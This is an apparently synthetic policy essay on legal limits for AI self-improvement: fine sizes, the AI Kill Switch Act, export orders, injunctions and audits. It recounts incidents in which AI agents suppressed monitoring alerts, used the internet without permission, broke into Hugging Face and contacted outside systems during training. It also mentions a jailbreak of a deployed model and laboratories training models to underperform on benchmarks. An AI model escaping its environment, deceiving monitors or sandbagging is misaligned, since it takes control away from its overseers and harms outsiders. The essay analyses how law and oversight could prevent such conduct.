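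It is unclear whether a limit on computing would slow progress at all, because people disagree about whether growth in computing caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that it did not. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who think Anthropic's spending on computing caused the gains. If the critics are right, a cap on computing would slow progress at the frontier, but it would also slow research done entirely by people.

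A limit on the share of research led by AI would be more relevant. If the legal maximum were 25%, just below Anthropic's own figure of 26%, a laboratory where AI led 260 of 1,000 research tasks could comply by giving its staff 40 trivial extra tasks. AI would then lead 260 of 1,040 tasks, exactly 25%, and the research would go no slower. The laboratory could also have an employee choose between two plans written by an agent and record the task as led by a person. Nor would the limit control the speed of research, because a laboratory that rents ten times as many chips can do ten times as much AI-led research at the same 25%.

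The most direct measure would be the rate at which capability grows, but METR's estimate for Anthropic shows how difficult it would be to use. If the law allowed 1.5 times the earlier rate, the lower end of METR's confidence interval would be at the limit, and the company's lawyers could point to other reasonable analyses with estimates as low as 1.1 times. Anthropic does not seem certain either. According to Hyperdimensional, it disclosed before its stock market listing in November that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

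Laboratories could also influence the score by training a model to do badly on the chosen benchmark, or by postponing the official test until the average rate looked acceptable. Even an honest laboratory would learn its rate only after the run, when it had already built the model. It could fairly object to a fine because, unlike a driver with a speedometer, it could not have checked its rate in time to slow down.

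According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far the most intelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before a system crosses each threshold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as control over when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Limiting capability levels fits the risk better than limiting the speed of progress, since slow progress toward a dangerous ability still reaches it. But a regulator has to measure levels with the same benchmarks, and a laboratory may discover that it has exceeded a limit only when the model is finished.

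Hyperdimensional opposes the whole approach because its author fears that policies against recursive self-improvement will treat ordinary uses of AI in AI research as harmful. The author would still support laws that keep people in real control of how AI systems develop their successors. A legislature could enforce those with fixed fines too, for example by requiring a working monitor on every training run and test above a certain size, and a named person's approval before each new run. A monitor is either on or off, and the laboratory knows which before it starts. OpenAI left its automatic monitors off during the July evaluations, so it would have owed this fine before any agent reached Hugging Face, and no one would have had to estimate how fast its models were improving. Such a rule is the closest thing in AI to a speeding ticket, though it would not slow development much.

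### The fines already in the statute books

No law yet sets a limit on self-improvement comparable to a speed limit. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* observed that there were no specific legal constraints on what laboratories may do with the resulting systems. Existing fines are mostly for failing to publish or report something, or for breaking a promise.

| Law | Maximum fine | Main grounds | Does it reach internal use? | Start |
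|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | Yes, for catastrophic risks | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Similar to California's | Yes, for catastrophic risks | 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, refusing information or access | Mostly no, before a model reaches the market | Fines possible since August 2026 |

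Illinois has a comparable measure, SB 315. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the California and New York laws as a transparency law. The fines in the two state laws in the table apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet would owe no fine under either.

SB 53 would have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face. It requires a laboratory to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI are more likely to qualify, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. But the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. If OpenAI had failed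 to report such a case in time, it would have owed at most $1 million.

The duty to follow one's own framework looks more promising, because it makes some voluntary promises binding. But a rule that a company announces in a blog post, such as OpenAI's pause after severe alerts, becomes binding only if the company also includes it in the framework it publishes under the law. Laboratories can therefore leave their stricter promises out of that framework. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of something like this, since it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He suspects that a laboratory will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". Fining companies for broken promises also gives them a reason to promise less, as with published policies in negligence cases.

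The European fine is much larger than the state fines, but unlike them it mostly excludes internal use, where the incidents of 2026 happened. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model responsible for most of the attack, so the fine in Article 101 would probably not have applied.

### How large does a fine have to be?

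The economist Gary Becker explained the basic logic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be what a company gains by breaking the rule, p the chance that the authorities catch it and F the fine. A company that cares only about money will obey if

p × F > G

If skipping a required wait is worth $1 billion to a laboratory and the chance of detection is 1 in 4, the fine has to exceed $4 billion to deter it. With a fine of $1 million, the laboratory expects to lose $250,000 and gain $1 billion. Even if detection were certain, the fine would still have to exceed $1 billion.

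A gain of $1 billion is plausible. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI was taking in money at a rate of almost $70 billion a year. If a 90-day head start raised that revenue by 10% while it lasted, it would be worth about $1.7 billion. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI earns $1 million in about seven and a half minutes. A fine of $1 million for each of the more than 80 times it lost control of its agents would come to about ten hours of revenue.

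The forum post *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent* focuses on the chance of detection. It describes a state that fines anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and gives the money to whoever reported them. Every colleague is then a possible informer, since reporting a team of 500 would earn $500,000. This could push the chance of detection close to 1. But an employer could offer to pay everyone's fines, which for a team of 500 would cost less than OpenAI's reported revenue for four minutes.

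The fine can be smaller if the authorities also take away what the company gained. A laboratory that is caught then loses both F and G, so the condition becomes p × (F + G) > G, and in the example the fine only has to exceed $3 billion. But part of the gain is a better model, which is harder to take back than money. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the algorithms it had developed with photos it had obtained deceptively. A laboratory that broke a waiting period could likewise be made to delete the successor that its model had helped to build too early. However, that successor might have helped to build two more models by the time the authorities found out.

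These calculations aim to make disobedience unprofitable. A fine can also serve as a charge for harm, like a carbon tax, leaving the company free to pay it and carry on. The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that the law should charge a price when officials know how much harm an activity does but not how much of it is desirable. A sanction, set high enough that almost nobody chooses to pay it, is better when officials know which conduct they want but cannot measure the harm. A sanction is clearly better for a missing monitor. A speed limit is a harder case, because nobody knows either the harm from one extra generation of models per year or the ideal number of generations. Amodei wants a limit because the harm might be catastrophic, which also points towards a sanction.

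### When a fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small can be worse than no fine. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of parents who collected their children late from ten nurseries in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Then six of the nurseries introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for being more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. A parking fine at the time was 75 shekels. In the nurseries with the fine, lateness rose over the next few weeks to about twice its earlier level. The nurseries abolished the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness stayed at the higher level.

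Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have been unsure how the nursery would react if they were late too often, and concluded from the small fine that nothing terrible would happen. Or they may have felt they were imposing on the teachers' kindness until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

The explanation about uncertainty also fits laboratories fairly well. A company that considers ignoring a safety practice now risks lawsuits, investigations and public anger, none of which it can estimate precisely. A law with a maximum fine of $1 million might replace part of this uncertainty with a known amount that the company can afford. Anthropic currently waits 14 days by choice. Since November it has also had public shareholders, who might ask why it gives up two weeks of progress if the fine for not waiting equals a few minutes of revenue.

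The nurseries are a poor guide in other respects. The researchers tested one tiny fine on parents who saw the teachers every day, so the result doesn't suggest that large fines fail. A fined laboratory would also get much more bad publicity than a late parent. Even after the fine, a victim could sue and use the violation as strong evidence of negligence, provided the new law leaves the right to sue intact. According to thezvi, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone would not ensure safety. If an agent that broke out during an illegal run did $500 million of damage, a $1 million fine could matter mostly because it helped the victims win in court.

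### Fines that grow with revenue or with time

Finland bases its larger speeding fines on the driver's income, so that rich and poor drivers feel a similar penalty. In 2023 the businessman Anders Wiklöf had to pay €121,000 for driving about 30 km/h over the limit. Article 101 works in roughly the same way for companies. If OpenAI's yearly turnover were $70 billion, the 3% maximum would be $2.1 billion, or 2,100 times California's maximum.

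This is still too little in the example, because with a 1 in 4 chance of detection, the laboratory expects to pay $525 million for a gain of $1 billion. The Commission also uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which understates the size of a fast-growing company. If revenue had tripled to $70 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be about $700 million.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a laboratory stands to gain from breaking a rule on training. A start-up with no customers and $10 billion of investors' money may gain more from a faster self-improvement loop than an established company does, and the European minimum of €15 million would hardly deter it. It might be better to base the fine on what the laboratory spent on computing for the prohibited work, divided by the chance of detection. If regulators catch one violation in four, a run that used $500 million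 of computing would lead to a $2 billion fine. Laboratories might understate the cost, but regulators could check it against suppliers' bills.

A fine can also grow for each day a violation continues, as under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The legislature then doesn't have to guess the total gain in advance. Suppose a laboratory earns an extra $20 million for each day it uses a model before the waiting period ends. If the chance of detection is 1 in 4, a fine of $80 million a day makes the violation unprofitable, however long it lasts. Once the regulator knows about the violation, the laboratory will almost certainly have to pay for each further day, so $20 million a day is about enough to make it stop.

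A daily fine needs to run from the day the violation began. If it ran from the day the regulator discovered the violation, the laboratory would pay nothing for the days before that. But backdating also means that the longer a laboratory stays silent, the larger the fine it faces if it confesses. Reducing the fine for laboratories that report themselves within a few days would help, as long as the reduced fine still exceeded what they gained from the violation.

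The European Commission has tried daily fines on Microsoft, with mixed results. In 2004 it ordered the company to give competitors the information they needed to make their software work with Windows. When Microsoft did not supply it properly, the Commission fined it €1.5 million a day for 187 days, a total of €280.5 million. The daily fine was only about 1.5% of Microsoft's daily revenue, and the company did not fully comply until October 2007. The Commission then added another €899 million, which a court later reduced to €860 million. The delay was tolerable in a dispute about software compatibility, but it would be far too long for a training run that may produce several generations of models in a few months.

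## Who could order a training run stopped?

A daily fine makes it expensive to continue an illegal training run, but the laboratory still decides when to stop. A shutdown order gives that decision to an official or a judge. No American statute clearly lets an official stop a training run because it is dangerous. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it had to use an export law. The main bill on the subject, the AI Kill Switch Act, is about models that companies already sell. As written, it would probably not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

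### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to switch off their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

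The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing at ordinary cloud prices. The revenue test, read literally, applies to each system separately, so a model released in March would fall outside the bill until the following January, when the laboratory might already have replaced it. CISA would have to update the definitions of companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, so it could close this gap.

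These companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off all its users, block one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also consider milder measures for smaller risks, such as slowing a system, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version.

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. An incident counts if a system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. It also counts if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary could therefore often act before anyone had suffered harm.

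After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may determine that an incident has occurred and order action proportionate to it. The company must also preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed the order. CISA then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

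Violating these emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in both cases after a hearing. $20 million is about a tenth of OpenAI's daily revenue, based on its reported revenue of almost $70 billion a year. The daily fine that failed to make Microsoft comply quickly was about 1.5% of Microsoft's daily revenue.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

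### Would it reach a model in training?

The bill never mentions training. Its sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the bill's target as incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", but also claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in.

That claim is doubtful. OpenAI had never sold the research model behind most of the attack, so the model does not meet the bill's requirements on availability and revenue. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during a test. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left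 before they reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would argue that its evaluation fell into that category.

CISA could extend the bill to unreleased models when it updated the definitions. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also set rules on which incidents count. But the bill's text lets CISA redefine only the companies and systems covered, so the exception for tests would remain.

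The OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September is a better example, because it was in a training run. If CISA had already extended the rules to unreleased models, the Secretary could probably have ordered OpenAI to stop the run. The bill requires, among other things, the ability to stop "inference", which means running a model to get output. Reinforcement learning depends on the model attempting tasks, so stopping inference would also stop the training. It would not stop an earlier stage in which a laboratory trains a model on a fixed collection of text, but a model at that stage takes no actions, so it has almost no way to break into other systems.

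Congress could settle this by amending the bill to cover training and internal use, and by making the exception for tests end when an agent leaves the test environment. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill and the ban in Khanna's bill would apply directly to training, but they would forbid whole classes of work whether or not anything had gone wrong.

### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees who were foreign nationals (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The department used laws that normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality.

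Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic called the method simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. It also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

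Negotiation ended the shutdown. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. No statute requires such approval. The Institute for Law & AI called the result a de facto licensing regime and urged Congress to pass a law creating a proper one.

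An order under export law could disrupt a training run indirectly, because giving a foreign employee in California access to controlled technology can count as an export. A laboratory with many foreign researchers would have to take them off the work, which might delay it for weeks. But American citizens could continue the run, and as AI agents do more of the work, the laboratory needs fewer people of any nationality. Such an order would therefore slow the most automated training loops least.

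### The European Commission and the courts

The European Commission has a clearer power over models on sale. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that refuses can be fined under Article 101, and the Union's courts can review the Commission's decision. These powers began to apply in August 2026.

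The European Commission can consider more kinds of danger than most American proposals allow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the European rules include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while American bills usually require dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the AI Act mostly excludes work before release, so the Commission could keep a model out of Europe while a laboratory in Texas continued training it.

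A court can stop a training run with an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. To get one before trial in federal court, a plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2008, when environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training to protect whales. The Court sided with the Navy and held that showing a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, though evidence about a single training run will often show no more than that.

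In an emergency, a judge can act within hours, sometimes before hearing from the defendant. But someone has to know about the run and have a legal claim against the laboratory. The states and nonprofits that sued in the autumn of 2026 want broader and more lasting restrictions. No court had ruled on these by late November.

### Anthropic's draft and the Stop Rogue AI Act

In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

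Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model. Independent evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that no other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

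Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. He has a point, since under the draft the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent before issuing its June order to Anthropic. Anthropic told reporters that the draft reflected a policy framework it published in June. But in that framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which is a much lower bar than an imminent risk.

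Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had said it would revise its draft after similar criticism from safety advocates.

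The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations control AI agents on their own networks, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a training run. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in September. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding the agents on a network, checking who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. A hospital, for example, could follow the standards to remove an agent from its systems. Gottheimer compares the idea to a driver's licence for every agent, but an agent that got in with a stolen password would appear to be someone else. News coverage since September mentions no vote on the bill.

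| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Does it reach training? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | Doubtful | In committee |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A national security concern | Indirectly, through foreign staff | In force; used in June |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Serious risk from a model on the European market | Mostly no | In force |
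| Injunction | A judge | A plaintiff shows likely irreparable harm | Yes | Several requests undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unclear | Under revision |

The Future of Life Institute proposed another bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December. According to the institute's summary, the bill calls for independent safety tests before companies use or deploy the systems it covers. If "use" includes internal use, a new model would need to pass the tests before a laboratory could use it to help train the next one.

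### When could anyone have stopped the July break-in?

Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act had been in force in 2026 and CISA had already extended it to unreleased models. The table shows what people knew at each stage and whether the Secretary could have used that knowledge.

| Date | Who knew what | Could the Secretary have ordered a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and the internet without permission during training | Yes, after OpenAI's report, due by mid-June |
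| 27 June | On-call staff at OpenAI had seen an alert about similar activity in the evaluation | Probably not, because of the exception for tests |
| 9 July | Agents had taken over a Modal customer's application, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge | No |
| 11–13 July | Agents were inside Hugging Face, and OpenAI still did not know | No |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unknown party | No, because nobody knew whom to order |
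| 20 July | OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack | Only if the exception did not apply, and a week too late |

The best chance to intervene came in late May, because those agents were in training and the exception for tests would probably not have applied. By mid-June an official could have read that agents were leaving one another messages and visiting websites without permission. No damage was known yet, so an order to halt all of OpenAI's training would have looked excessive. An order to cut the agents' internet access and turn on the monitors would have been more proportionate. The bill seems to allow this, since shutting a system down is only one example of what the Secretary may order. It might have prevented the break-in if it had also applied to later evaluations.

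Even without the exception for tests, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July to report the alert of 27 June, and by then the agents were already inside Hugging Face. With a 24-hour deadline, CISA would have known about the alert 13 days before the main intrusion. An official would still have had to recognise the danger in an alert that OpenAI's staff had considered and dismissed.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that it is "very unlikely" the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The timing of the July attack supports his view, since the attack lasted two and a half days and the government learned who was behind it more than a week after it began.

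Requiring laboratories to have a working off switch may help more than giving governments the power to order its use. According to California, the training run in September continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escaped agent. If laboratories had been required to have a system that could stop a run automatically when a monitor raised a severe alert, it would have acted faster than any government department.

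### What an order can do that damages cannot

An order to stop a training run can interrupt a break-in, which an award of damages cannot do. But the official who gives the order has to decide before knowing what harm would occur, whereas a court awarding damages already knows what harm was done.

How certain the official should be depends on the cost of stopping and the size of the possible harm. In an invented example, a two-day stop costs the laboratory $1 million. If the worst likely result of continuing is the hospital's $2 million loss, the stop is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in exceeds 50%. If the agents might instead do $1 billion of damage to a power grid, the stop is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 0.1%. This is the Hand formula's comparison, with the stop as the precaution.

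An official who ordered a stop after every warning would often be wrong to do so. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and only a few of those incidents are known to have affected outsiders. If each incident had led to a separate two-day stop, OpenAI would have lost at least 160 days of testing, including tests for dangerous abilities. Stopping a model that customers rely on can also cause harm, for example if a hospital uses it to check prescriptions. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules.

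An order also doesn't compensate anyone. If the agent reached the hospital before the order, the hospital would still have to sue for its $2 million. The duty to preserve weights and activity records could help it prove its case. But the bill exempts companies' submissions to the Secretary from public-records laws, so the hospital would probably have to get the evidence from the laboratory through a lawsuit.

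### Appeals and political misuse

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a laboratory has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The laboratory can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts and offers no compensation for a mistaken one. A private plaintiff who obtains a temporary injunction in a federal court generally has to provide security for the defendant's losses in case the injunction proves wrong, but the federal government is exempt.

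The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security, so he might use the shutdown power against a company he dislikes. Thierer considers misuse or unforeseen problems "far more likely" than a successful emergency shutdown. The conditions for an order offer limited protection, because officials could claim that almost any advanced model is concealing an "intention" from a monitor, and the company might find it hard to disprove this.

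The June order against Anthropic easily raised suspicion because the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, then shut down the company's best models without giving it a detailed written explanation. There is no public evidence that the earlier dispute influenced the order, and the government lifted it in less than three weeks. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review, so Anthropic had no easy way to test the government's reasons in court.

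Other governments have noticed that their companies and ministries depend on models that the US government can switch off. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions a report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Any American power to stop models used abroad will make such talk harder to counter, even if no official ever misuses that power.

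Anthropic's draft would guard against misuse by requiring a judge's approval first. That suits a planned release, which can usually wait a few days, but it is too slow for an agent already inside a hospital's network. Congress could instead let the Secretary stop a run immediately for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A mistaken or vindictive order would then halt a laboratory's run for three days unless the government could defend it in court. By comparison, the Commerce Department took 18 days to fully lift its export order against Anthropic.

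### Should obeying an order protect a laboratory from lawsuits?

The AI Kill Switch Act does not address this, so ordinary law would apply. Suppose the agent enters the hospital's network at noon, the Secretary orders a stop at two o'clock, and the laboratory obeys within minutes. The laboratory should still pay for the damage done in the first two hours if carelessness caused the escape, because its later obedience has no bearing on that damage.

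An order to slow the agent down is a harder case, because the agent might still delete more files. The laboratory could argue that it did what the government asked, but it was free to do more, and it knew far more about the agent than the Secretary did. If obeying such an order protected laboratories from liability, one that noticed an escape would have a reason to wait for instructions when it should be switching the agent off.

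Customers who lose a service have a weaker claim. If the order disables an airline's booking assistant, the laboratory has broken its contract only because the law required it to. American contract law generally excuses a company in this position, unless its own fault led to the order. A laboratory that fears it was at fault might hesitate to obey, because it could owe thousands of customers for the interruption. Congress could remove that risk by protecting the laboratory from claims over the interruption, while leaving the hospital free to sue over the escape.

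## Could any of these rules be enforced?

An official can stop a training run only if she knows it exists, and a victim can sue a laboratory only if he can identify it. Most of the evidence of both is on the laboratory's own machines. Tax authorities have a similar problem, since taxpayers know their income better than the state does. They cope mostly by requiring records and penalising people who can't produce them. Much of that approach would work for AI, but lawmakers first have to decide what they are regulating.

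### Where does a regulated loop begin?

Ordinary machine learning already uses models to train other models. FineWeb-Edu, for example, used a language model to rate web pages. A rule on self-improvement has to distinguish this practice from agents designing the next frontier model.

Two proposals from 2026 differ widely in what they cover. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by California Democrat George Whitesides, would have a federal agency track the ability of AI systems to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" AI. According to Common Dreams, Representative Ro Khanna's planned ban would cover AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. The table applies both wordings to five cases.

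| Case | Whitesides's wording | Khanna's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A model rates web pages for a training set, and nobody checks the ratings | Probably covered | Not covered |
| An agent writes training code, and an engineer reviews every change | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| One model grades another's attempts in reinforcement learning | Covered | Probably not covered, because people chose the objective |
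| Agents design each run, and an employee clicks "approve" | Probably covered | Not covered, if the click counts as human input |
| Agents design the runs and rewrite the graders without approval | Covered | Covered |

Whitesides's bill only requires testing and disclosure, so its broad wording does little harm. The same wording would be far too broad for a ban, because it could forbid filtering web pages. Khanna's wording is narrow enough for a criminal law but too narrow for most other purposes.

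A legislature could use a broad definition for low-cost duties, such as keeping logs, and a narrow one for bans and prison sentences. The broad definition could cover any process in which a model's output changes the parameters, training data or grader of a frontier model without a person approving each change. It would also have to disregard approvals given without real review, such as those of an employee who approves 4,000 runs in an eight-hour day, spending about seven seconds on each.

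The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses a gap in the ARCH Act, which might not count a loop of many small training runs as one large run. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts the original training together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the start-up that improved a downloaded model in 300 rounds of 10^24 operations would have a frontier model. However, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. If agents discover training methods that need a tenth of the computing, a model as capable as today's best could fall below the threshold, and officials could not bring it under the bill without a new law.

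### What auditors and evaluators can see

Training happens in private data centres, so outsiders need a way to inspect it. Illinois's SB 315 requires laboratories with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this duty as the first of its kind in the United States. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laboratory must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, and the state's attorney general can ask for the whole report.

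An auditor can find out whether a laboratory has the monitors it claims and whether its staff follow up alerts, but she normally checks only a sample. Suppose a laboratory carries out 10,000 training runs in a year and leaves the monitor off in 20 of them. If she checks 100 runs at random, she has an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If she checks 1,000, the chance is 88%. If every run automatically records whether its monitor was on, she can check all 10,000 with a short program.

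Yearly audits also come too late to prevent most accidents, and the laboratory chooses and pays the auditor. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed the quality of auditors. AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. SB 813 would have allowed the state to approve private bodies to certify laboratories, and an early version gave certified companies some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would encourage laboratories to volunteer for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

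The FRONTIER Act would discourage lenient assessments by requiring the largest laboratories to use licensed verifiers. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the laboratory had failed to fix it. Congress may not keep such a provision. CSIS recounts that lawmakers in New York and California put mandatory outside evaluations into their frontier AI bills but removed them before the bills became law.

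Evaluators embedded in a laboratory could notice a problem while it is still developing. One with staff-level access might have asked in May why OpenAI's agents were using a message board. Khanna's bill would require such access. When access is voluntary, the laboratory sets the limits, as OpenAI did when it excluded its safeguards from the outside investigation of the July attack.

Even with full access, the evaluators could not read everything. Anthropic's monitor blocked at least 21,000 agent actions in August. In a team of ten, each evaluator would have to review about 100 per working day, and the team would still see only what the laboratory's own monitor had caught. The evaluators would do better to test the monitor, for example by secretly having an agent attempt something forbidden.

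### What insiders, reports and computing bills reveal

A whistleblower can reveal things that don't appear in a log, such as an executive's order to call capability research "safety work". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the European Union's AI Office now has an online tool for such reports. Illinois bars laboratories from retaliating against employees who report problems and from using contracts to silence them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act is weaker. It lets anyone report an incident confidentially but doesn't protect the job of an employee who does so, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes.

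Whistleblowers can only report what people have noticed. The OpenAI staff who erased the agents' message board did not know what it was, so none of them could have reported it. This limitation will grow as agents do more of the work.

Incident reports have a similar weakness. Under SB 315, a laboratory has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the laboratory knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have argued that the 72 hours began on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The law also requires summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These might have been more useful, because they don't depend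 on anyone having noticed an incident.

Reports also depend on what counts as an incident. Unlike California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts a "loss of control" even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI might have had to report most of its 80-plus cases. But the bill does not define the term, so a laboratory could argue that an agent it stopped within minutes was never out of control.

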